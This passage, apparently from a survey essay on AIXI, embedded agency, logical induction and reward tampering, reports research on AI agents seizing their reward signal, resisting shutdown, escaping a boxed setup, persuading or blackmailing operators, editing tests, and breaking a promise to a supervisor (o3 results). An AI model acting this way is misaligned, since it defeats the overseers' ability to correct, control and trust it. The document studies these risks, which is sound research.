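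No program could generate those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce them. They also find that Solomonoff's rescaling removes the problem in every deterministic computable environment. It is unknown whether rescaling helps in environments that involve chance.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in a theory called space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment, and the environment can overwrite them like any others. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be much use as a theory of intelligence.

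### A theory of embedded agents that cooperate with their copies

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, co-written by Hutter, combines joint AIXI's single sequence with hypotheses rich enough to include the agent. These hypotheses, called "universes", are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates on both, so choosing an action can change its beliefs about the rest of the world.

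The agent evaluates each action by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory instead considers only what the action would cause. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential version partly because it permits more cooperation, and partly because present-day AI models also estimate which events tend to follow others and don't easily distinguish causation from correlation.

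Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the prisoner's dilemma when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the copy does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so a causal reasoner defects. An evidential reasoner cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice as itself.

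In the paper's main example, two identical agents play this game repeatedly without knowing that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent random draw. An agent's estimate of the chance that the other cooperates would be higher if it learned that it was itself cooperating than if it learned that it was defecting, and the difference equals the current probability that the other is a copy. Since the other's cooperation is worth 2 to an agent and its own defection is worth 1, cooperating has the higher expected value once that probability exceeds one half.

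Suppose that α is 10 per cent, that 5 per cent of independently drawn strategies would defect for ever against a defector, and that half of the others drop out in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Independent strategies that fit | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% | Defect |
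| 3 | 16.9% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

From the fifth round on, both agents cooperate. But the 5 per cent of strategies that always defect never drop out, so if α is below about 4.8 per cent, the probability never reaches one half and both agents defect for ever.

Meulemans and colleagues argue from Occam's razor that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents. But their formula already includes that reduction, because it draws one strategy for a pair of copies and two for independent players. That leaves α to account for roughly the length of the instruction "the other player is a copy". With the numbers above, a 4-bit instruction would lead to cooperation and a 5-bit one to permanent defection, so the result depends on the choice of universal machine.

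The general theorems assume that the agent gives some weight to the actual universe, which includes the agent itself, and some probability to every possible history. Its predictions of its own actions and percepts then almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, the agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly correct about what actually happens. If all the agents share a prior, their behaviour also approaches an equilibrium defined by the real similarities between them.

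To show that agents can meet the first assumption, the paper extends reflective oracles to universes. It also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal mixture of machines that can query an oracle about the predictions of that same mixture. The inductor gives no weight to output that a machine never produces, which makes it more like Solomonoff induction. However, all the agents must use the same prior, and they can query the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only approximately.

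The equilibrium result is much less informative outside simple repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. The agents can get stuck avoiding actions they wrongly fear, as the agent with two levers did.

### Does the omission disqualify AIXI?

Bensinger concludes that Solomonoff induction is not a viable foundation for AI because of the boundary it draws between the agent and the world, not because it is uncomputable. He is right about self-modification in AIXI as Hutter defined it. The formula assumes that the same rule will choose every later action, so AIXI cannot compare a future in which it has rewritten that rule with one in which it hasn't. Wyeth, who defends AIXI on most other points, agrees that the original model does not address self-improving AI.

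A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an introduction to these problems, thinks that no repair would make such an ideal useful. Solomonoff induction in effect searches all practical strategies and follows the best ones, but that search isn't a practical strategy. Any averaging over hypotheses that a computer can do is already part of some single program that Solomonoff induction considers, so the ideal only describes what one could gain by going beyond computers. On this view, a strong chess player doesn't approximate the rule "consult every chess player and weigh their advice by past results", even if the moves are much the same.

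Another commenter pointed to chess programs, which play well using a shortened version of the perfect method. The first commenter replied, much as Sterkenburg argues, that the ideal doesn't explain why one shortened method works better than another. This objection applies to using AIXI as a design, but not to using it to find out what a theory of embedded agents would need.

The complaint that AIXI ignores its own place in the world covers several separate problems, and researchers have made progress by changing one assumption at a time. Joint AIXI no longer treats actions as free inputs, reflective oracles allow the hypotheses to include agents again, and Self-AIXI drops the assumption that the agent's later choices will be optimal.

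In a newer theory, Meulemans and colleagues describe an embedded agent that has a model of itself, but its full planning rule ignores that model and assumes the best later choices, as AIXI does. The versions that plan a fixed number of steps ahead do use the self-model, but can fail to converge. The versions proven to converge plan further and further ahead, so they rely on the self-model less and less. None of these versions yet gives a satisfactory account of an agent that expects damage or an upgrade to change how it chooses.

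It is unclear how much this matters for building capable AI. Wyeth notes that the standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect agents based on them to reach general intelligence. People also got by for thousands of years while believing in a soul separate from the body, and pain kept them away from most dangers. Wyeth therefore suspects that small changes to AIXI would be enough. Language models are an imperfect comparison because they learn from text that describes computers and AI systems, and their own earlier output is part of the sequence they continue. They can therefore form beliefs about their hardware that AIXI's definition rules out.

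Wyeth adds that it would be comforting to prove that self-improvement requires a solution to embeddedness, because developers could then try to avoid the kinds of training that produce such a solution. Nobody has proved this. He warns that even if it were true, AI systems well beyond human ability might themselves work out how to build embedded successors.

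## Uncertainty about the results of calculations

An embedded agent has limited time to think, so it often knows which calculation would answer a question without knowing the answer. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. A short program would eventually print the digit, but no computer could run it for long enough. Someone with no other information should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 per cent. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about how a hidden coin has landed because thinking for longer could in principle remove it.

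Solomonoff induction is never uncertain about what a program will output, because its definition treats every program as if it had already run. Once it has seen enough digits of π to identify a program that generates them, it is almost certain of all the later ones. Its total log loss on the digits is limited by the length of a short program that computes π. A person who gives each possible value of a distant digit a probability of 10 per cent loses about 3.3 bits per digit, so their total loss grows without limit. They look like a terrible predictor by comparison, although nobody with the same computing power could do better.

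Ordinary probability theory has the same gap, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains with the 87,653rd digit of π. Under the theory's rules, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is a 7. In formal logic, any true statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", then implies that the digit is a 7. So anyone whose probabilities obey the rule must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated it.

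*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) explains why Solomonoff induction can't be repaired by numbering all the sentences of arithmetic and asking it to predict which are true. The predictor would have to assume the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard rules for whole numbers, and there are infinitely many of them. The universal prior gives a total probability of zero to the sequences that satisfy these axioms without contradiction, because even a program that flips coins has no chance of printing one. Bayes' rule can't update on an event with probability zero.

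### Beliefs as prices in a market

Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed logical induction to fill this gap. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as market prices and require that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

1. A slow but reliable program publishes proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
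2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30 per cent.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that produces its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.
4. Every day, one works out what each trader's holdings would be worth under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.
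5. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to its losses across all these valuations but no limit to its gains. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. Before the proof it has at most nine shares, so it risks at most $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is certain to be worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day. The profit reaches $500 after 1,000 days and keeps growing without limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

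A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, buying one share of each costs 90 cents and is sure to return $1. A trader only has to spot one kind of mistake, whereas a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to predict all the data.

The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. This causes trouble with a sentence such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". If it costs less, it is true and traders should buy it. If it costs 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then have some price in between at which it does neither. (Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random.)

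The proof that logical inductors exist shows how to build one. The method is to list every polynomial-time trader and pool them in a single fund, adding one trader each day. Each trader gets a fixed budget, and those further down the list get less influence, much as longer programs get less weight in the universal prior. On day n, the reasoner searches for prices at which the fund would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that the search succeeds. The fund's total gain can therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, the fund would too, so no trader can.

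### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor can learn to recognise true statements long before anyone could prove them. For example, a program might quickly list theorems whose proofs take ever longer to find, with the first taking 1 day, the second 10 days, the third 100 and the twentieth 10¹⁹. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

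For a list of positions in π so distant that their digits can't be calculated in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents if no polynomial-time method can pick out the positions where a 7 is more likely. Prices also come to reflect logical relationships. If a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs eventually add up to about $1, even while the reasoner doesn't know which is right.

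Logical induction can also predict ordinary data. Sentences that the axioms do not constrain can stand for the bits of a sequence, such as the images from a camera. The probabilities that the reasoner would reach after unlimited thought then dominate the universal prior M, but M does not dominate them. Domination here means that they give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it.

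| | Solomonoff induction | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What it assigns probabilities to | Sequences of symbols | All sentences of a formal language |
| What it combines | Every computable hypothesis | Every polynomial-time trader |
| Can a program carry it out? | No | Yes, for the prices on any given day |
| Main guarantee | Total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the length of its program | No trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk |
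| When the guarantee says something definite | At every length of sequence | Only in the long run |

Nobody can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on the sentence they care about, and the theorems do not ensure sensible answers to questions about impossible situations. Such questions matter for decisions, because an agent whose program will in fact cooperate with its copy may need to ask what would follow if that program defected.

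### A guarantee without a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for their recipe's running time, because the running time depends on the order in which the recipe lists traders and tries prices. They call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

A logical inductor also has to be slower than the traders it resists. If a program could compute each day's prices in polynomial time, a trader could run it to check whether "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" was true before trading. It could then buy one share if the sentence was true or sell one if it was false, wait for the proof or disproof, gain at least 50 cents, and repeat. Putnam's argument against computable predictors is similar.

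Predicting how soon the prices become accurate is even harder. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of $1. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price is ever too far from $1 after a calculated day. The price of a sentence without a proof would eventually be too far, because it settles below $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in general.

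The logical induction criterion does not restrict a reasoner's prices on any particular day. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its prices on day 23 were changed to zero. Solomonoff induction can also make a bad forecast at any time, but its total log loss is limited to a definite number of bits, and logical induction has no comparable limit.

A reviewer of an earlier paper from the same institute saw this as a reason to do other research. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, rather than what happens after unlimited time. A system could meet the earlier paper's standard while being certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computing would correct it. As an example of more promising work, the reviewer cited a modification to Q-learning, a common way to train systems with rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good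 situations are, and the modified version reduces the problem.

Soares agreed that such work is worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it anyway. He described his institute's approach as starting with Solomonoff induction "and working inwards". When another reviewer complained about exponential running times, he replied that even a hopelessly slow program was progress when the existing ideals were uncomputable. This fairly describes what logical induction achieved, but it doesn't answer the reviewer who asked about fixed systems, because any system people use will stop calculating at some point.

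### Demski on changing one's mind by thinking

Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs after observing something with certainty. A logical inductor can also revise its beliefs by thinking longer about what it has already seen. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski concludes that Bayes' rule is not the only rational way to change one's mind. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) takes its title from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued that evidence is often uncertain, as when someone glimpses a piece of cloth in poor light. Jeffrey called the opposing view "dogmatic probabilism". Jeffrey doesn't seem to have been worried about limited computing, but in a talk in June 2020 Demski presented his own change of view as a consequence of logical induction.

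Defenders of Bayes' rule often argue that if an imaginary bookmaker knew in advance that someone would revise their beliefs in any other way, he could sell them a series of bets that is sure to lose them money. Demski doubts that the bookmaker should have this knowledge, since people who are still thinking can't predict what they will conclude. He still thinks rational beliefs must meet other conditions, such as eventually settling down. Otherwise, a trader could keep making money by buying a share whenever it was cheap and selling it whenever it was expensive.

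Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee even this if the true explanation is missing from the reasoner's hypotheses. Suppose someone considers only two possibilities, that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. The coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times and so on. After the first run, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the heads-biased hypothesis. After the second they are 16 to 1 against it, after the third about 2 million to 1 in favour, and after the fourth about 2 × 10³¹ to 1 against. Solomonoff induction would learn the pattern, because a short program produces it. A bounded Bayesian might swing back and forth for ever with growing confidence, which a logical inductor can't do, even if none of its traders encodes the pattern.

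Demski also sees a possible benefit for safety. If beliefs can change without a new observation, a teacher could give an AI system direct feedback on abstract matters, such as how to think about a problem. Solomonoff induction can easily represent such feedback only as more data to predict.

Demski is right that a theory of bounded reasoning has to allow for beliefs that change through thought. Such a theory can still keep much of the older ideal. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey all the ordinary laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that applying the usual formula for conditional probability to a logical inductor's prices yields another logical inductor, so Bayes' rule remains a permissible way to learn.

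Wyeth accepts that Solomonoff induction is probably an unrealistic model of bounded reasoning, but he still values AIXI as a limit that bounded agents might approach. Anyone who builds an approximation has to deal with limited computing somehow, and he doubts that their method will determine the important properties of the first superhuman systems, except possibly those that build their own successors. He is enthusiastic about logical induction but not convinced that it will last, so he is unwilling to abandon Solomonoff induction for it.

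His caution about choosing a bounded theory seems sensible, because logical induction implies so little about any particular day. But his exception could cover many cases. AI systems already write and check code, and a system that checks a program must often judge what the program will do without running it on every input. Solomonoff induction doesn't explain how to make that judgement well.

### Practical strategies inside an impractical reasoner

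The critic of the malign prior argument, nostalgebraist, also wrote the comment on *Embedded World-Models* saying that no repair would make such ideals useful. The comment also appeared as a separate post, *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), and applies to logical induction as much as to Solomonoff induction.

He complained that such an ideal searches all practical strategies without being one itself. In logical induction, the strategies run in polynomial time and the search takes longer, so anything a designer can build is one of the strategies being searched. If someone discovers a fast way to guess which equations have solutions, that method is already on the list of traders, and the theory doesn't explain how it works or how to find it. Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this when they write that logical inductors invent their theories "by sheer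 brute force".

One reader answered that this was like rejecting fluid dynamics because all we need is aeroplanes. In his view, an engineer can start from an ideal and add assumptions until the problem becomes manageable. For example, it is very hard to work out in general how a depth-sensing camera has moved through a room, but a method that needs little computation works if one assumes that the scene has only shifted or turned between two images. When the system fails, the engineer knows which assumptions to suspect first. nostalgebraist replied that general theories can be valuable, and that he denied only that this type of theory can explain why one practical method works better than another.

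He supports this with the infinite series for π, which all converge to the same number but give very different results if stopped early. Ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.04, whereas the first term of one of Ramanujan's series gives π to within a ten-millionth. Calling the Ramanujan result a shortened calculation of π doesn't explain its accuracy, because the ten-term sum is also a shortened calculation of π.

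Another reader suggested that the more general a problem is, the more its solution must resemble brute-force search, so the best practical system might be a limited search with a lot of computing power. nostalgebraist accepted that this might be true, but still found it odd to tell someone to search all the procedures they could ever use, since those procedures already include every way of searching they could carry out.

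The objection applies to anyone who recommends a system merely because it approximates one of these ideals. It is too strong if it means that designers can learn nothing from the search itself, because what is practical depends on how much time is available. Suppose that 100 predictors each take one second to run. A designer with two minutes can easily average them, though one with only a second cannot. The average loses at most 6.6 bits more than the best of the 100, and the designer can use this bound to decide whether to average them or to use the time on a single, slower predictor.

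Logical induction also contains explicit ideas about how to combine strategies. One is to let the strategies see the combined forecast and bet against its inconsistencies, and another is to make their bets change gradually so that stable prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that these ideas will lead to practical methods. They point out that many successful programs combine the predictions of several models, as Solomonoff induction does, though this resemblance doesn't show that the theory led to the programs. Their paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether a small market of traders would predict the results of long calculations better than a single well-trained model.

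## Agents that interfere with their own reward

A reasoner with unlimited computing power knows what every program will output, but it still has to learn which program describes its world. For AIXI, that includes learning where its reward comes from. AIXI's definition includes a reward to maximise but no task, and the people who send the reward hope it will be high only when they get what they want.

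### How an agent comes to prefer the signal to the task

Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and each evening a supervisor writes a score between 0 and 1 on a board. A camera reads the score, and the robot receives it as its reward. The task hypothesis is that the reward depends on how well the robot sorted the parcels, and the signal hypothesis is that the reward is whatever number the camera reads. As long as the robot only sorts parcels, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so their relative weight doesn't change.

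The robot could test which hypothesis is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose good sorting earns 0.9 a day and the test uses up a day's work. If the task hypothesis is right, the robot loses 0.9 once. If the signal hypothesis is right, it gains an extra 0.1 that day and every day afterwards. For a robot that plans m days ahead, the test is worthwhile if the signal hypothesis has more than 9/(9 + m) of the weight.

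| Days the robot plans for | Weight above which the test is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% |

A robot that plans for 1,000 days would therefore run the test even if it gave the signal hypothesis only a 1 per cent chance. It would then receive a reward of 1, because the signal hypothesis is true of a machine whose reward arrives through a camera. From then on, holding up the card would earn more than sorting parcels. Anyone who took the card away would lower the robot's reward, so a good enough planner would also have a reason to stop them.

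In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI that had access to a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. A reward maximiser would set the box to deliver the highest reward for ever. It would then only have to keep its own code intact, so it would behave like an agent that aims only to survive. Agents that seek a fixed goal or correct predictions would use the box too, since it can make the goal appear achieved or supply data that is trivial to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no use for the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it made up. However, Ring and Orseau supplied the box, so their result doesn't show that an agent would discover or obtain such control by itself.

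### Six assumptions about advanced agents

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes in an unknown world. They point out that such an agent may conclude that "what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself", and that no observation can refute this. In the parcel example, the card can refute the task hypothesis, but nothing the robot could see would count against the signal hypothesis.

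In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lead author Michael Cohen discusses how each of the paper's six assumptions might fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment | The agent never wonders where reward comes from, because it isn't trying to get reward |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | Its designers make it pessimistic, or add penalties for departing from an imitator |
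| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis | It has only ever seen chess boards |
| 4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other, at a small cost according to both | It cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Its designers seal it in a room |
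| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to an agent that runs the test and then prefers the signal. Assumptions 5 and 6 are needed to conclude that it would take control despite human opposition. Cohen thinks this would kill everyone, because securing the signal permanently means removing anyone who might interfere. Most of the assumptions contain words like "likely" or "probably", so this is a plausibility argument, not a theorem about AIXI.

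Cohen supports the first assumption in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* by arguing that a very advanced agent will notice any explanation of its rewards that people can think of. This is hard to dispute for AIXI, which considers every computable explanation.

The third assumption matters more than it appears to in the robot example. Each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight, whereas planning ten times as far ahead makes up for only about 3.3 bits. If the signal hypothesis took 100 bits more to write than the task hypothesis, the robot would have to plan for about 10³¹ days before the test was worthwhile. Cohen accepts that a program which has only played chess could have a similar bias towards the task hypothesis. "Reward comes from winning" is much shorter than a description of the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that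 records the result. He expects the bias to be small in agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need a model of it anyway.

In his essay, Cohen estimates the chance of existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more, even on assumptions he considers optimistic. Of the 61 percentage points he allows for survival, he assigns 48 to people preventing dangerous AI and only 10 to the assumptions happening to fail in every dangerous system. His estimate therefore depends mostly on guesses about laws and developers, which the theory of AIXI does not cover.

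Everitt and Hutter's *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives the problem without a universal prior. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's actions could affect its reward. One remedy from the same line of work is an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function (the rule that turns observations into reward), so it gains nothing by changing the function. Cohen objects that such an agent would still want to control the function's inputs. In the parcel example, it would leave the scoring program alone and hold up the card.

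He thinks an off-switch doesn't remove the incentive either. Even an agent that can't conceive of someone pressing the switch can conceive of a power cut, so it would prefer plans that would keep working after it lost power, such as starting a second program to guard the reward signal.

### BoMAI, an agent in a locked room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a modified agent that should lack the incentive to seek power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. It runs in episodes of fixed length and is designed to maximise only the reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends.

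BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise, so it gains nothing from power outside the room. Short episodes also make experiments harder to justify, as the table for the parcel robot shows. With a one-day horizon, the robot needs to be 90 per cent sure of the signal hypothesis before the test is worthwhile.

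But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could learn a false model in which its current reward depends on outside events, such as what someone outside does tomorrow. Such a model could fit all its data. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to models that need more memory, and assume that a dangerous model that predicts accurately always needs more memory than the true model. A harsh enough penalty brings the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models as close to 1 as one likes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes to explore on its behalf.

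The evidence for the assumption about memory is weak. It comes from a public leaderboard of game-playing programs, where, among programs with above-median scores, those for larger environments used more memory. This is a comparison across different games, but the proof requires a comparison between models of the same room.

BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a bad answer and try again, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against it. They take blackmail more seriously, but note that the operator can defeat any threat by doing nothing once outside. They offer only informal reasons to expect BoMAI to be safe before it has learned enough for the theorem to apply. They expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward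 well before it could make elaborate plans about a world it never sees.

BoMAI needs far too much computation to build, but Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems could copy its safety features. These features limit what an agent can do. An agent that cares only about one episode in a closed room can't run a factory or manage a year-long project. In his essay, Cohen doubts that developers who aren't worried about this danger would accept the inconvenience.

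### The inner alignment objection

AIXI's goal is built in, whereas training only makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. Training could therefore produce a system whose goal is reward, the task itself, or something else that coincided with both during training. The inner alignment problem is whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers trained it on. A commenter on Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* objects that AIXI does not capture this problem.

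The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes a related point in his blog post "Reward is not the optimization target". He argues that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming the system's goal. A chess program can win nearly every game and collect nearly all the available reward while representing nothing except chess. If advanced systems turn out like that, they won't look for the source of their reward, and the first of Cohen's assumptions fails.

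Cohen concedes the point about chess but not the general claim. He imagines dropping an agent into one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to use its early rewards to work out what produces reward in each game, then do more of it. An agent that earns high reward in a wide range of settings must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately. He argues that an agent that had learned this strategy would find that it works elsewhere too.

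Turner's side also points out that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine, the brain chemical often compared to a reward signal. Cohen answers that this would matter only if human goals came entirely from learning by reward, and that many, such as sexual attraction or an infant's instincts, plainly don't. His reply weakens the comparison with people but doesn't support the final step of his argument. The video games show that a capable agent can treat reward as a goal when it has no other guide to success, but not that it would do so in a warehouse where it already knows what a well-sorted parcel looks like.

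Wyeth partly translates the problem into AIXI's terms. AIXI has to learn how its environment generates reward, and a bad prior could leave it with a lasting false belief about this. From the outside, an agent that wrongly believes reward comes from stacking boxes looks much like one that wants to stack boxes. He admits that the translation relies on a distinction between goals and beliefs that is fragile in this field. The translation also leaves out the objectors' concern that a network might learn how to get reward without having reward as its goal.

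He also expects future systems to resemble AIXI more closely. Current models mostly don't receive rewards while people use them. But developers want models that keep learning during tasks lasting weeks, and those models would be updated on rewards many times during a task. Developers might even show the rewards to the model. Wyeth considers three ways a system trained like this could still pursue something other than reward.

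- Rewards stop updating the system once it is in use, and whatever it was optimising no longer makes sense.
- The system becomes much more capable, reflects on its situation and stops caring about reward, perhaps while pretending otherwise.
- It only ever cared about a substitute that went along with reward, and one day the two come apart.

Wyeth has come to worry less about the last two. A goal that suddenly changes with the date would be like the grue hypothesis, and he asks why a system that generalised so badly about its goals wouldn't also lose its abilities. This argument counts against bizarre substitute goals more than ordinary ones. "Sort the parcels" is at least as simple as "make the camera read 1", and a robot with either goal could plan equally well. Wyeth says that he remains confused about the question, and that a system that does pursue reward is also dangerous by default.

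### Measuring what trained models are after

Whether trained networks pursue reward is partly an empirical question. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous tendencies, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. He defines reward hacking as earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on it. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by going round in circles, but it had no concept of reward to seek. A model that avoids cheating only because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

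Behaviour in ordinary training can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader (the automated process that scores its work) and one that aims to help its users both do whatever scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes models' beliefs about the grader and checks whether their behaviour changes accordingly.

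1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. Half of the text was about each authority.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority wanted and never showed a model acting on it.
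3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each style appeared. If each copy leans towards the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model sides with the grader.

The conflict between authorities turned out to be necessary. In early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style. Højmark and colleagues tested the full method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, though a model meant to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

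They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

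Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one condition the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and in the other they said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
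|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A task about falsifying records gave a similar pattern. Training that rewards cheating seems to have the same effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for one model, compared with 33 for its original version. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

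These results come from short tasks and a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding with the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Olmo's training also may not produce reward-seeking.

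The evidence on the inner alignment objection is mixed. The late version of o3 had a concept of its grader and acted on it against its developers' wishes, so trained networks can come to pursue something close to reward. But the early version did this much less, and Olmo apparently didn't do it at all, so Turner's warning that reward doesn't automatically become the goal still holds.

### Whether the evidence supports the argument from AIXI

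Working out what the grader wants earns reward in almost any environment, so training on many environments will tend to strengthen this strategy. Højmark and colleagues expected their result for this reason, which has nothing to do with Solomonoff induction.

Two recent works express arguments of this kind mathematically. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start.

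Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes, spread evenly over some number of environments. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward in 1,000 episodes if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 episodes if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes, however many environments there are.

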